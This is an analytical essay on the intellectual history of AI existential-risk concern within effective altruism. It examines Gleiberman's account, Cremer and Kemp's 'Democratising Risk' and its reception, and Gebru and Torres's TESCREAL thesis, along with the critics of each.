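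At that stage the institute wanted money to bring about superintelligence. The turn to safety came with a change in the calculation, which Bostrom set out in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that settling our local supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Speed would therefore be valuable, but preventing extinction would matter more, because extinction would eliminate the whole future and a delay would only shorten it. If civilisation could last a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth as much, on average, as starting ten million years sooner. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

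Gleiberman interprets this turn, and Yudkowsky's own switch to safety, as "inoculation", meaning admitting a danger in advance to protect the larger project from attack. Her main evidence for a deliberate strategy is Hughes's advice, which was about public support for transhumanism in general. She infers Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's motives from the result. Beard and Torres give the simpler explanation that people who spent years thinking about what these technologies could do gradually noticed that they could also cause harm.

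Beard and Torres divide research on existential risk into three overlapping waves. The first began with a 2002 paper by Bostrom and combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. Bostrom's definition of existential risk reflected transhumanist values. One of his four kinds of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which people survive but never become posthuman. Someone content with humans as they are might not consider that a disaster.

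The second wave came with effective altruism, which most researchers from the first wave embraced. It brought money and many new people, and kept the aim of creating as much value as possible. But Beard and Torres write that it had no prior commitment to transhumanism. In their account, members began by fighting poverty, asked whether that was the best way to help, and added farm animals and the far future as causes. In 2015 Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a new definition of existential risk as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Their definition did not mention technological maturity. This history is more generous to the movement than Gleiberman's, although Torres also co-wrote the TESCREAL thesis, which treats transhumanism and effective altruism as parts of one bundle.

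The third wave has drawn in earth scientists, disaster researchers and others from outside the original circle. They pay more attention to how societies become vulnerable and to environmental dangers such as climate change, whereas the first wave concentrated on a few new technologies. The newcomers' different priorities are some evidence for a founder effect. But they also brought their own specialisms, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from escaping the founders' influence.

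Fear of machines is also much older than this lineage. Beard and Torres trace the idea of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Bill Joy warned in Wired in 2000 that some new technologies might be too dangerous to develop, and the cosmologist Martin Rees included AI among the threats in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. Neither man's concern for humanity's survival depended on hope for a posthuman future.

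Transhumanism explains the preferred remedy for AI risk better than it explains the fear of it. Joy wanted people to give up certain kinds of research. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be a "huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, and Gleiberman quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute making a similar point in 2018. People who believe this will want to build machine intelligence safely rather than not at all. Yet Soares and Yudkowsky, who are central to the lineage, later called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would probably not have done so if concern about safety had only been a way of promoting the technology.

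### How the view spreads

A founder effect can outlast the founders' direct influence only if something sustains it. Ahmed and colleagues described one such mechanism in the journal First Monday in 2024. They treat the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists four places in its summary of the research where the community forms and passes on its views: careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

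These activities reinforce one another. A student who finds the subject through a forum can get careers advice from people who already think AI is the most important problem. She can learn from forecasts how urgent it is, find something to work on in papers, and win a prize that may bring her money and the attention of possible employers. She may then take a job in a technology company, a university or a government office and bring the community's assumptions with her. Ahmed and colleagues think that spreading into these institutions gives the community a lasting voice in debates about AI.

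Essay contests can direct clever people's attention to questions that the founders thought important without requiring anyone to agree with the founders' answers. In an early example, which Beckstead entered in 2011, Bostrom's institute invited essays on "crucial considerations" for humanity's future. The winner went on to help found the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022, a contest for students offered up to $15,000 for an essay on Ord's book about existential risk, and gave entrants a free copy on request.

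*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a related weakness. Researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which let them avoid academia's problems but may also have lost them some of its strengths. If one circle writes the reading lists, judges the prizes and hires the winners, a mistake by its founders could go uncorrected for a long time.

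But any field that lasts has to recruit and train people. Malaria researchers have journals, conferences, prizes, and senior colleagues who give careers advice. Describing how a view spreads does not by itself show whether the view is correct. The important question is whether outsiders can correct the community's mistakes, and the account from Ahmed and colleagues is more useful for finding where such correction could fail than for showing that it has failed.

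### Concealment and conviction

Gleiberman describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". Everything she cites about the founders' early views was public, and she deliberately did not seek access to private channels. Popular books also discussed AI risk. Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), one of the main introductions to the movement, ends with a chapter on Bostrom's argument and the case for making AI friendly, though Singer tells readers not to mind if such discussions lead in strange directions.

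That shows the views were not secret, but the founders could still have misled people. Someone who read MacAskill's columns on malaria and the ice bucket challenge had no reason to search a utilitarian forum for his views on extinction. The evidence best supports a charge of selective emphasis. Campaigners of all kinds start with their most appealing example, but effective altruism had more to lose by doing so because it had asked people to trust it for being unusually candid about where money did the most good.

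One reader on the movement's forum replied that the ambiguity Gleiberman describes is inherent in effective altruism. The principle "do the most good with limited resources" does not favor any cause until somebody adds assumptions. It may lead to malaria nets if influencing the distant future is hopeless, or to AI safety if doing so is both possible and overwhelmingly important. This is a good answer to the claim that the founders must have designed the vagueness, since any principle so general would be vague. It does not explain why people who already believed that influencing the distant future was possible and overwhelmingly important kept illustrating the principle with causes like malaria nets.

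Giving What We Can's original pledge also counts against Gleiberman's conclusion that the founders considered fighting poverty merely a first step in converting recruits. The pledge at first covered only the fight against poverty, so it excluded the organisations the founders supposedly had in mind and would have been an odd way to raise money for AI safety. A simpler reading is that Ord and his colleagues believed in both causes and thought poverty was easier to explain. Gleiberman grants that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good, which fits this reading better than the idea that the founders used poverty to disguise their real aim.

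We cannot infer from the dates why the founders held their views. Ord came across existential risk in a philosophy department in 2003, through Bostrom, who was writing papers about it. He may have accepted the idea because he admired Bostrom or because he could not find a flaw in it, and the record would look the same either way. A utilitarian could also have reached the idea without Bostrom. As Beard and Torres note, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already observed that human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view. Different utilitarian founders might well have become concerned about existential risk eventually, though they might have thought of nuclear war first.

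The founders' early enthusiasm for transhumanism cannot be the whole explanation for the focus on AI risk, because it extended to life extension, cryonics and mind uploading, which never became priorities on anything like the scale of AI. Gleiberman lists grants that suggest some support for the rest of the transhumanist programme, including over $8 million from Open Philanthropy for research on ageing and nearly $3 million for brain mapping. AI safety could have grown more because of the strength of the argument for it, the progress of AI itself, or a preference for causes that sounded respectable.

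Her chronology counts most against another group of critics, who say that Silicon Valley money diverted a movement for the poor. Gleiberman calls this an oversimplified and revisionist history. Ord, Matheny and Shulman were all writing about these subjects by 2007, four years before Moskovitz and Tuna's support helped GiveWell begin looking beyond proven charities. In the second paper, however, Gleiberman also says that longtermism reflects the financial interests of the movement's funders. These views are consistent only if the donors chose to expand a cause that the founders had already picked. Then their money could explain why so many people now work on AI risk, but not why the movement first took it up.

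## Cremer and Kemp on an unrepresentative field

Gleiberman used the founders' values to explain how AI risk got onto the movement's agenda. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both existential risk researchers, asked how such values still affect the research. When they posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, Cremer was at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp was at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argue that one school of thought dominates the study of human extinction and that few people share its values. Where evidence is thin, they say, researchers' preferences help decide which dangers come first, and AI ends up ahead of dangers that scientists understand much better, such as climate change.

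Cremer and Kemp criticize an academic field, which they call existential risk studies, rather than effective altruism as a whole. The two overlap heavily, because effective altruists fund much of the field and work in it. But Cremer and Kemp do not try to explain why someone who joined the movement to buy malaria nets would later switch to AI.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant school the techno-utopian approach and say its three pillars are transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Together these imply that protecting a future with vast numbers of enhanced or digital people, living longer and happier lives than ours, can matter more than helping people alive today. Estimates of how many people could live in the future depend heavily on the transhumanist pillar. Matheny's low estimate was 10¹⁶ if humanity never leaves Earth, while Bostrom's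 estimate was 10⁵⁸ if it spreads to other stars and runs minds on computers.

These values entered the field through its definitions. In 2013 Bostrom described four kinds of existential catastrophe, all failures to reach or make use of "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. By this definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

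Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, does not mention technology. Cremer and Kemp think it brings back the same values less openly, since Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) ends with an admiring account of expansion into space. They prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect, because readers can see his values and allow for them.

Cremer and Kemp treat the approach as an ideal type, a simplified model that no single author has to fit exactly. To show that it dominates, they note that Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative had 24. They admit the comparison is imperfect. The alternative had been out for only three years, and people cite a founding paper for many reasons besides agreeing with it.

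### From rare values to a ranking of dangers

The evidence that few people hold these values is fairly weak. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Total utilitarians can be only a fraction of that group. But no moral theory had majority support, and deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, had only slightly more than consequentialism, at about 26%, so a field built on deontology would have been almost as unrepresentative of philosophers.

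For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp rely on a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. As they acknowledge, the survey describes people who joined a transhumanist organisation and doesn't show how many others would agree with them. In studies of public attitudes to future generations, answers varied with the context and the wording. Cremer and Kemp are probably still right that very few people accept all three pillars, because any combination of three demanding philosophical positions is likely to be rare.

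Cremer and Kemp also call the field elitist. They use the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, technology fortunes pay for much of it, and moral philosophers dominate its upper levels. As evidence that the field's scholars influence decisions as well as publish ideas, Cremer and Kemp say that the UN Secretary-General had taken up the idea of existential risk in a major report, that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had cited Ord, and that a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government.

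Cremer and Kemp think the field favours dangers that scientists know little about, because it asks whether each danger could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future. A field that searches for a single hazard capable of killing everyone, they write, "will end up writing science fiction". Climate scientists have a great deal of data, which limits the scenarios anyone can propose. A researcher who adds up the likely deaths from heat, floods and failed harvests, and finds that some people survive, concludes that climate change is not an existential risk. In 2021 nobody had data on a superintelligent machine, so nobody could rule out a scenario in which one killed everybody. Ord named AI as the largest source of existential risk over the next century, and also called the case for it the most speculative he made for any major risk.

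Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each danger adds to the overall chance of extinction, including indirectly. For example, a drought might weaken several governments, which then mishandle a pandemic. They argue that as long as the evidence doesn't settle how the dangers rank, any ranking will partly reflect researchers' "personal preferences, biases, and imagination".

This is a good criticism of the field's question, but much of it would apply no matter who asked it. A thousand people chosen at random from the world's population would also find AI harder to rule out than climate change if asked which could kill everyone. To connect the ranking to the field's unusual values, Cremer and Kemp would have to show that people with other values rank the dangers differently given the same evidence, but they don't make that comparison.

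It is also unclear whether techno-utopian preferences would make people more or less worried about AI. People who long for a future full of benevolent machines have a motive to believe that machines are safe. But their preferences may also affect what they think about. Someone who has spent ten years imagining what AI could do will have thought of more ways for it to go wrong than someone who has spent that time studying rainfall.

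Cremer and Kemp say that being unrepresentative does not make the approach's philosophy wrong, but they think it makes relying on that philosophy alone a gamble with other people's lives. They also argue that a more diverse field would be more accurate, and cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a more uniform group whose members are individually better. In Hong and Page's model, however, everyone agrees on which solutions are better, and the members differ only in how they search for them. The model is therefore a reason to recruit more disaster researchers and climate scientists, but it does not show that people with different moral values would improve the field's estimates.

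The revised version, Cremer and Kemp's book chapter *Democratising Risk* (2024), opens with a new list of highlights. In it they write that the approach is aligned with the interests of elites who are contributing to existential risk. This moves them closer to a sociological explanation, though they add no test of it. They barely changed the passages comparing AI with climate change, and kept the remark that the danger comes from a kind of system nobody has ever built. That remark has aged badly, because researchers can now look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems that do much of what Ord only imagined.

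### The footnote on stopping AI

If advanced AI might kill everyone, an obvious precaution is not to build it. Cremer and Kemp noticed that the field's best-known books rarely recommended this. Ord proposed research into making AI safe rather than a moratorium or democratic control. Most of the field preferred "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that they arrive in the safest order. Cremer and Kemp could not see why controlling the timing of many connected technologies across the world would be easier than banning a few.

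Researchers who worried about engineered pandemics were often more willing to stop research. Some wanted to end gain-of-function experiments, which alter viruses in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp offer two explanations for the difference. Stopping biological research might be more feasible, although they had seen no convincing argument that it was. Or the difference might be "about desire, not tractability", since AI is central to the future techno-utopians hope for and gain-of-function experiments are not.

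Here Cremer and Kemp come closest to explaining the field's views on AI by what its members want, and later events provide a test. If hope for AI made people unwilling to stop it, those most committed to a techno-utopian future should have kept resisting a halt as AI advanced.

Several of them instead led calls for one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote *Life 3.0*, one of the books Cremer and Kemp list as techno-utopian. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that six months was not enough and that governments should halt large training runs indefinitely and worldwide. He and Soares repeated the demand in their 2025 book. In October 2025 the institute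 organised another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it.

The views of a handful of prominent people don't establish what the typical researcher wanted, but the footnote's explanation should have fit these people best. The timing also suggests that feasibility mattered more than desire. There is no sign that Yudkowsky or Tegmark lost interest in a future with advanced AI between 2021 and 2023. But AI improved rapidly in that time and the public began to pay attention, which made a halt seem more urgent and less politically hopeless.

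Feasibility was a better explanation in 2021 than Cremer and Kemp allowed. Governments fund much gain-of-function research and can stop it by withholding grants, as the United States did for some experiments between 2014 and 2017, while companies in several countries were competing to build AI. Cremer and Kemp cite the 1976 convention against the military use of weather modification in response to such doubts. The convention seems to have curtailed research on the subject, but no large industry depended on weather weapons.

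A narrower version of their suggestion is consistent with this evidence. The 2023 letter expressed hope for a flourishing future with AI, and the 2025 statement set conditions for lifting the ban. Neither called for giup up advanced AI permanently. A long pause fits techno-utopian reasoning well, because by Bostrom's figures a small reduction in the chance of extinction is worth millions of years of delay. Under that reasoning, however, permanently renouncing AI would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Techno-utopians can evidently accept postponing AI for safety, but the calls for a pause don't show whether they could accept a decision never to build it.

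The open letter was almost eighteen months old when the revised chapter appeared in September 2024, but Cremer and Kemp kept the footnote nearly word for word.

### How the movement received the paper

Cremer knew the movement well. In 2017 the German weekly Stern introduced effective altruism to its readers through a profile of her, then aged 22, according to *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article about the movement. The profile contrasted an "old Zoe", who sold fair-trade coffee for charity, with a new one who looked for more effective ways to do good. She and Kemp still called themselves longtermists when their paper came out, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind.

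Cremer described the paper's reception in a 2021 post on the movement's forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The published text was version 28, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers were helpful. Others, often senior scholars, told the pair privately that they and their institutions could lose funding if they criticised the movement's central figures, and some tried to stop publication. Cremer wrote that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism tended to react more negatively. She said she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

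Funders quickly denied that they penalized critics. MacAskill offered to help pay for serious criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker wrote that papers like this one would not count against anyone, and a third said that whoever had warned Cremer did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These assurances are welcome, but if scholars hold back criticism because they expect a penalty, the field loses that criticism whether or not any funder would have imposed one. A dozen people wrote to Cremer privately to thank her or to say they had been afraid to speak.

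It later emerged that Émile Torres, by then one of longtermism's fiercest critics, had worked with Kemp on an early draft. One commenter called it deceptive not to have disclosed this, and asked whether it explained the hostility. Cremer replied that the three had stopped working together because they disagreed about tone and aims, that she and Kemp had rewritten the paper almost completely, and that none of the objections she described had concerned Torres.

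Cremer returned to the subject in a 2023 Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, written after the arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of the movement's biggest donors. In February 2022 she had spent an hour in MacAskill's office proposing reforms, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, rewards for whistleblowers and democratic control of some grants. She writes that the movement adopted none of them, although it ran an essay contest inviting criticism and its members left 253 comments on her paper.

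In the essay, Cremer also describes a social mechanism that the paper lacked. Members of any group want their peers' approval, and effective altruists win it by having "impact". Trials limit what anyone can claim about the impact of malaria nets, but claims about the far future have no such check, so high-status members can redefine what counts as doing good, and others follow. Cremer writes that members in 2015 won respect by checking the trials before they donated, while later members won it by co-authoring machine-learning papers at big AI laboratories.

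Cremer's best evidence is a draft leaked to her in 2019. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were testing a score called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value") for people who attended its conferences. The draft subtracted points for an IQ of 100 and added points only for an IQ above 120. People who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked on AI or for effective altruist organisations scored highest. Cremer confronted the person behind the draft, who said the centre had dropped it.

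The draft shows that somebody at the movement's central organisation wanted to score people partly on whether they worked on AI. If the organisation had seriously used such a score, it would have steered invitations and attention towards people working on AI. But the designers would have produced the same score if they had first concluded that AI was the most important problem and then looked for people to work on it. The draft is therefore evidence of how the movement might have reinforced its ranking of problems, but it is weak evidence of where that ranking came from.

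### The replies

Some replies dispute the first premise, that the field rests on the three pillars. Several reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field. One commenter on Cremer's post thought that most recent work on longtermism did not rely on transhumanism or total utilitarianism at all.

Another commenter, who recommended grants, accepted that such values were influential but denied that the field's priorities depended on them. They imagined someone who rejects transhumanism, wants eight billion ordinary people to keep living happily on Earth for 100,000 years, and cares about each future generation only 1% as much as the present one. The commenter argued that this person would, for many practical purposes, make the same choices as a techno-utopian.

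The arithmetic mostly supports this. If people live for 80 years on average, about ten trillion will be born in that time. At 1% each, they count as much as 100 billion people today, or about twelve times the world's population. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth roughly a billion present lives. So a person with fairly ordinary values could put AI first if the risk is large and work on it can reduce it. That person would have no reason to pursue the tiny probabilities for which Bostrom needed his enormous numbers. The reply therefore weakens the link between rare values and the focus on AI, but it makes the estimate of the risk matter more, and Cremer and Kemp consider that estimate speculative.

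Other critics accepted that the field was unrepresentative but asked why that should count against it, since specialised communities usually are. One commenter asked whether it would be wrong for an animal-rights funder to prefer applicants who care about animals. Another noted that the scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose methods Cremer and Kemp admire, are also disproportionately white, male, Western and highly educated. The same commenter added that independent central banks seem to work well without being democratic, and that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were right about women when most people were wrong.

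Cremer answered that the paper had never proposed replacing experts with citizens, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change work alongside the IPCC. Others added that the IPCC has authors from around the world and reaches its conclusions by consensus, and the critic partly withdrew the comparison. On Bentham and Mill, one commenter replied that people remember the minority views that turned out to be right and forget the far greater number that did not. The commenter also distinguished a minority that contradicts a firm majority opinion from one that studies something most people have never considered. In 2021, concern about extinction by AI was closer to the second case, so its unpopularity was weak evidence against it.

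This part of the debate is about what ordinary people would choose if they had the time and the information. The critic who raised the IPCC expected a global citizens' assembly to cut spending on AI safety, pandemics and nuclear war. Another commenter asked whether the people, the explanation or the case itself would be to blame if a random group of well-informed people rejected the field's case. Cremer and Kemp write that citizens are often more risk-averse than their governments, and that many people complain the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. If the same is true of AI, a more democratic field might worry about AI just as much and be more willing to ban it.

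The grantmaker also questions how values could affect the ranking at all. Cremer and Kemp spend many pages on the definition of existential risk, but the grantmaker thinks people who disagree about the size of a risk mostly disagree about what will happen. Two researchers could adopt the same definition, or keep the study of extinction separate from its ethics as Cremer and Kemp recommend, and still differ widely about AI because one expects companies to lose control of it and the other does not.

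Cremer and Kemp could reply that temperament and hope especially influence forecasts made with little evidence, so a disagreement that looks factual may not be purely factual. That worry was reasonable in 2021, when both researchers would have been guessing about machines that did not exist. It becomes less reasonable as the machines are built, because both researchers can now check some of their guesses.

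## The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Cremer and Kemp described a field that rests on three philosophical positions. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use seven to explain why companies are racing to build AGI: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for these in 2023 and published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in First Monday in April 2024.

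Torres had belonged to the TESCREAL communities for about ten years and had worked on AI safety before turning against them. Gebru, whose 2022 essay had already attacked effective altruism, wanted to trace the influence of eugenics on AI. In a 2023 discussion, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they recalled that their draft kept stalling because each person they named belonged to so many overlapping groups, so they started using the acronym to save space.

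Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that they drew on leading figures' writings, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Like Gleiberman's archive, this evidence shows who knew whom and what they published better than it shows how many people in a group hold a given view.

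### Seven ideologies and how they connect

| Ideology | Central idea | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | Technology should free people from ageing, death and other limits; the first organised transhumanist movement | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will learn to improve themselves and quickly surpass human intelligence | Ray Kurzweil |
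| Cosmism (in its modern form) | People should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

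Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and derives effective altruism from rationalism, and longtermism from effective altruism. In this account, rationalists try to reason as well as possible, and they become effective altruists when they apply this habit to morality. Effective altruists who then accept Bostrom's estimates of the future population become longtermists, and AGI matters to them more than anything else because it could create that enormous future or prevent it.

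The TESCREAL thesis's explanation of why effective altruists care about AI risk describes some members' reasoning well, but it is less accurate as history. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that rich people should give far more to famine relief, long before rationalist blogs existed, and GiveWell's founders came from finance. Ord learned of existential risk years before he thought of Giving What We Can, so he did not need effective altruism to lead him to it.

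### The grounds for treating them as one

Gebru and Torres claim that the whole bundle descends from eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer, so any change would take generations. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, and the second wave, which Gebru and Torres date to the 1990s, took up that possibility.

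Transhumanism connects the two. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* dates the word to 1957, when Huxley, a biologist and a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society, used it in his writing about the idea. Torres says some eugenicists had by then asked why they should stop at improving the human stock if they could create something better than human. Modern transhumanists say they want people to choose enhancements freely, but Torres replies that such "liberal" eugenics would probably restrict freedom in practice.

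Huxley's influence on transhumanism is well documented, but connecting transhumanism to a fear of AI takes a further step. Someone can believe that a badly designed machine might kill everybody without believing anything about heredity or human improvement. And if descent from eugenics tainted effective altruists' work on AI, it would also taint their work on malaria. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who developed the randomised experiment, was a committed eugenicist, and the trials behind malaria nets depend on his method.

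Gebru and Torres also argue that eugenicists' attitudes survive in these communities, above all in a preoccupation with IQ. Several prominent longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and intelligence. In the article series *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) reports finding a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a graduate student, wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised for the email in January 2023. The score that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism once drafted, which gave points for a high IQ, also fits this pattern.

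These examples are good reasons to worry about how the movement treats people, but they don't predict well who will put AI first. One of Torres's examples is Singer's 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?*, which defends killing some severely disabled newborns, yet Singer is best known for his work on poverty and animals.

Another argument for the thesis is that the same people belong to several of the groups. Torres's main example is Bostrom, who took part in the extropian movement, expects superintelligence, has worked with Goertzel, and helped to found longtermism. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru adds that members of the different groups attend one another's conferences. But Bostrom fits the thesis unusually well, since few people have belonged to so many of the groups. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked in 2024 that he had apparently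 become great friends with the cosmists without ever meeting one.

Gebru and Torres also point to common funders, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Jaiswal reports their estimate that these and other current or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. But the total combines money spent for opposite purposes. Moskovitz has paid for much of the research on how AI could go wrong, while Andreessen invests in AI companies and campaigns against restrictions on them.

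The remaining common feature is the hope that AI will bring utopia, along with the fear that it will destroy everyone. Gebru and Torres compare this to religious teaching about the end of the world. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan answers that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. Brennan is in favour of religion if it means working with others for a better world. This answers the use of religion as an insult, but it leaves open whether people who expect either paradise or extinction judge evidence about AI as calmly as they would evidence about malaria.

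### One project of building and warning

Torres thinks the profit motive explains most of what oil companies do, but half or less of what AI companies do. Google and Microsoft invested because they expected to make money. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), Torres said the people who started the leading AI companies had other reasons. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, for example, were involved in TESCREAL circles before they co-founded DeepMind, and believed that superintelligence would be the most important event in history. Torres concludes that without the seven TESCREAL ideologies, we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now.

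Good evidence supports the influence on DeepMind's founders, but the conclusion goes beyond it. The researchers who founded the field of AI in the 1950s already hoped to build machines with general intelligence, three decades before organised transhumanism. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the thesis highly polemical and says it ignores strands in the history of AI that do not fit it. Torres replied that what counts as polemical depends on the reader. Gebru gives a more useful answer, that other scholars have found eugenic undertones in the work of the field's founders too. That would extend the influence of eugenics back to the 1950s but make the later ideologies less necessary to the explanation.

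Commercial motives may also explain more than Torres allows. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how interest in AGI revived in the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI adopted the term, which they later made central to their marketing. Investors' hopes can keep a company on the course its founder chose, even after most of its staff have stopped sharing the founder's hopes.

Gebru and Torres use the same explanation for why people fear AI as for why they build it. Torres says AI safety grew out of the same movement as the AI companies. Yudkowsky, now among the best-known advocates of stopping AI, helped DeepMind find funding, and Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI. Gebru describes a cycle in which people alarmed by one company start another to build AI more safely. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic's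 founders left OpenAI because they were dissatisfied with it. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company within months.

On this account, warnings about extinction also protect AI companies. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that those building AGI use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm their systems already do. A company that presents itself as humanity's guardian can treat complaints about underpaid data workers or biased outputs as minor. Gebru recalls that on CNN, Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, dismissed her concerns about language models as much smaller than his own.

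This is the strongest part of the thesis, because warnings did help to start the companies. But a warning can speed up what it warns against without being part of the same project. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped to start the American effort to build one. Gebru herself thinks Musk warns of catastrophe whenever he cannot control the leading company. If so, his warnings come more from rivalry than from a shared philosophy.

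Gebru and Torres also have an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on their historical argument about eugenics. Engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for. Nobody can write a complete list of tests for a system meant to do everything, so Gebru and Torres consider such a system unsafe by design and think researchers should build tools with well-defined uses instead. They therefore oppose building AGI on safety grounds, which is close to the position Yudkowsky eventually reached.

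### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Brennan concedes that the label identifies something real. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread to other stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant who heard about American politics would notice how much Democrats and Republicans have in common, such as choosing leaders by voting. Outsiders new to the AI debate are in a similar position, and a name for the shared assumptions helps them.

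Brennan objects that Torres treats these assumptions as if everyone in the conversation believed all of them. An effective altruist can be persuaded that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. James Hughes, who in 2002 had urged transhumanists to give up their libertarian roots, similarly argued with Eli Sennesh in a June 2023 reply, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, that the acronym joins philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets and works as a left-wing conspiracy theory.

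Torres has partial answers to both objections. The paper says that many people who work on AGI reject these views or do not know how close their employers are to them, and some of Torres's contacts at DeepMind are critics of the bundle. But the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI, and these views could drive it even if most of the people involved have never heard of them. Torres told Hendrix that left-wing transhumanists had contributed little to the more libertarian strain of thought that influenced the companies, but granted that their complaint that the left lacks an equally compelling vision of the future may have some merit.

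These answers protect the claim about companies by narrowing it. If the thesis concerns only the ideas of a few founders and funders, it does little to explain why thousands of ordinary effective altruists rank AI risk highly. If it concerns the wider membership, Brennan's point applies, and researchers would have to ask members what they believe.

The charge of conspiracy theory is too strong for the paper itself. Gebru and Torres work mostly from published writing and public connections, and their argument doesn't depend on secret coordination. Shazeda Ahmed, who studied how the AI safety community recruits, told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism. This gives outsiders some justification for tracing and naming the network, since members may not disclose their affiliations themselves.

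But the label invites the kind of reasoning that Hughes and Sennesh had in mind, because nearly any attitude to AI can count as confirmation. Critics can read enthusiasm as hope for utopia and worry as fear of losing it. Gebru did not count Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as part of the bundle. When he began to warn about extinction, she connected the change to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and took it as a sign that the movement is a secular religion. Tegmark may have influenced him, but a critic who treats every convert as evidence of the movement's influence cannot learn anything when someone outside the group changes his mind.

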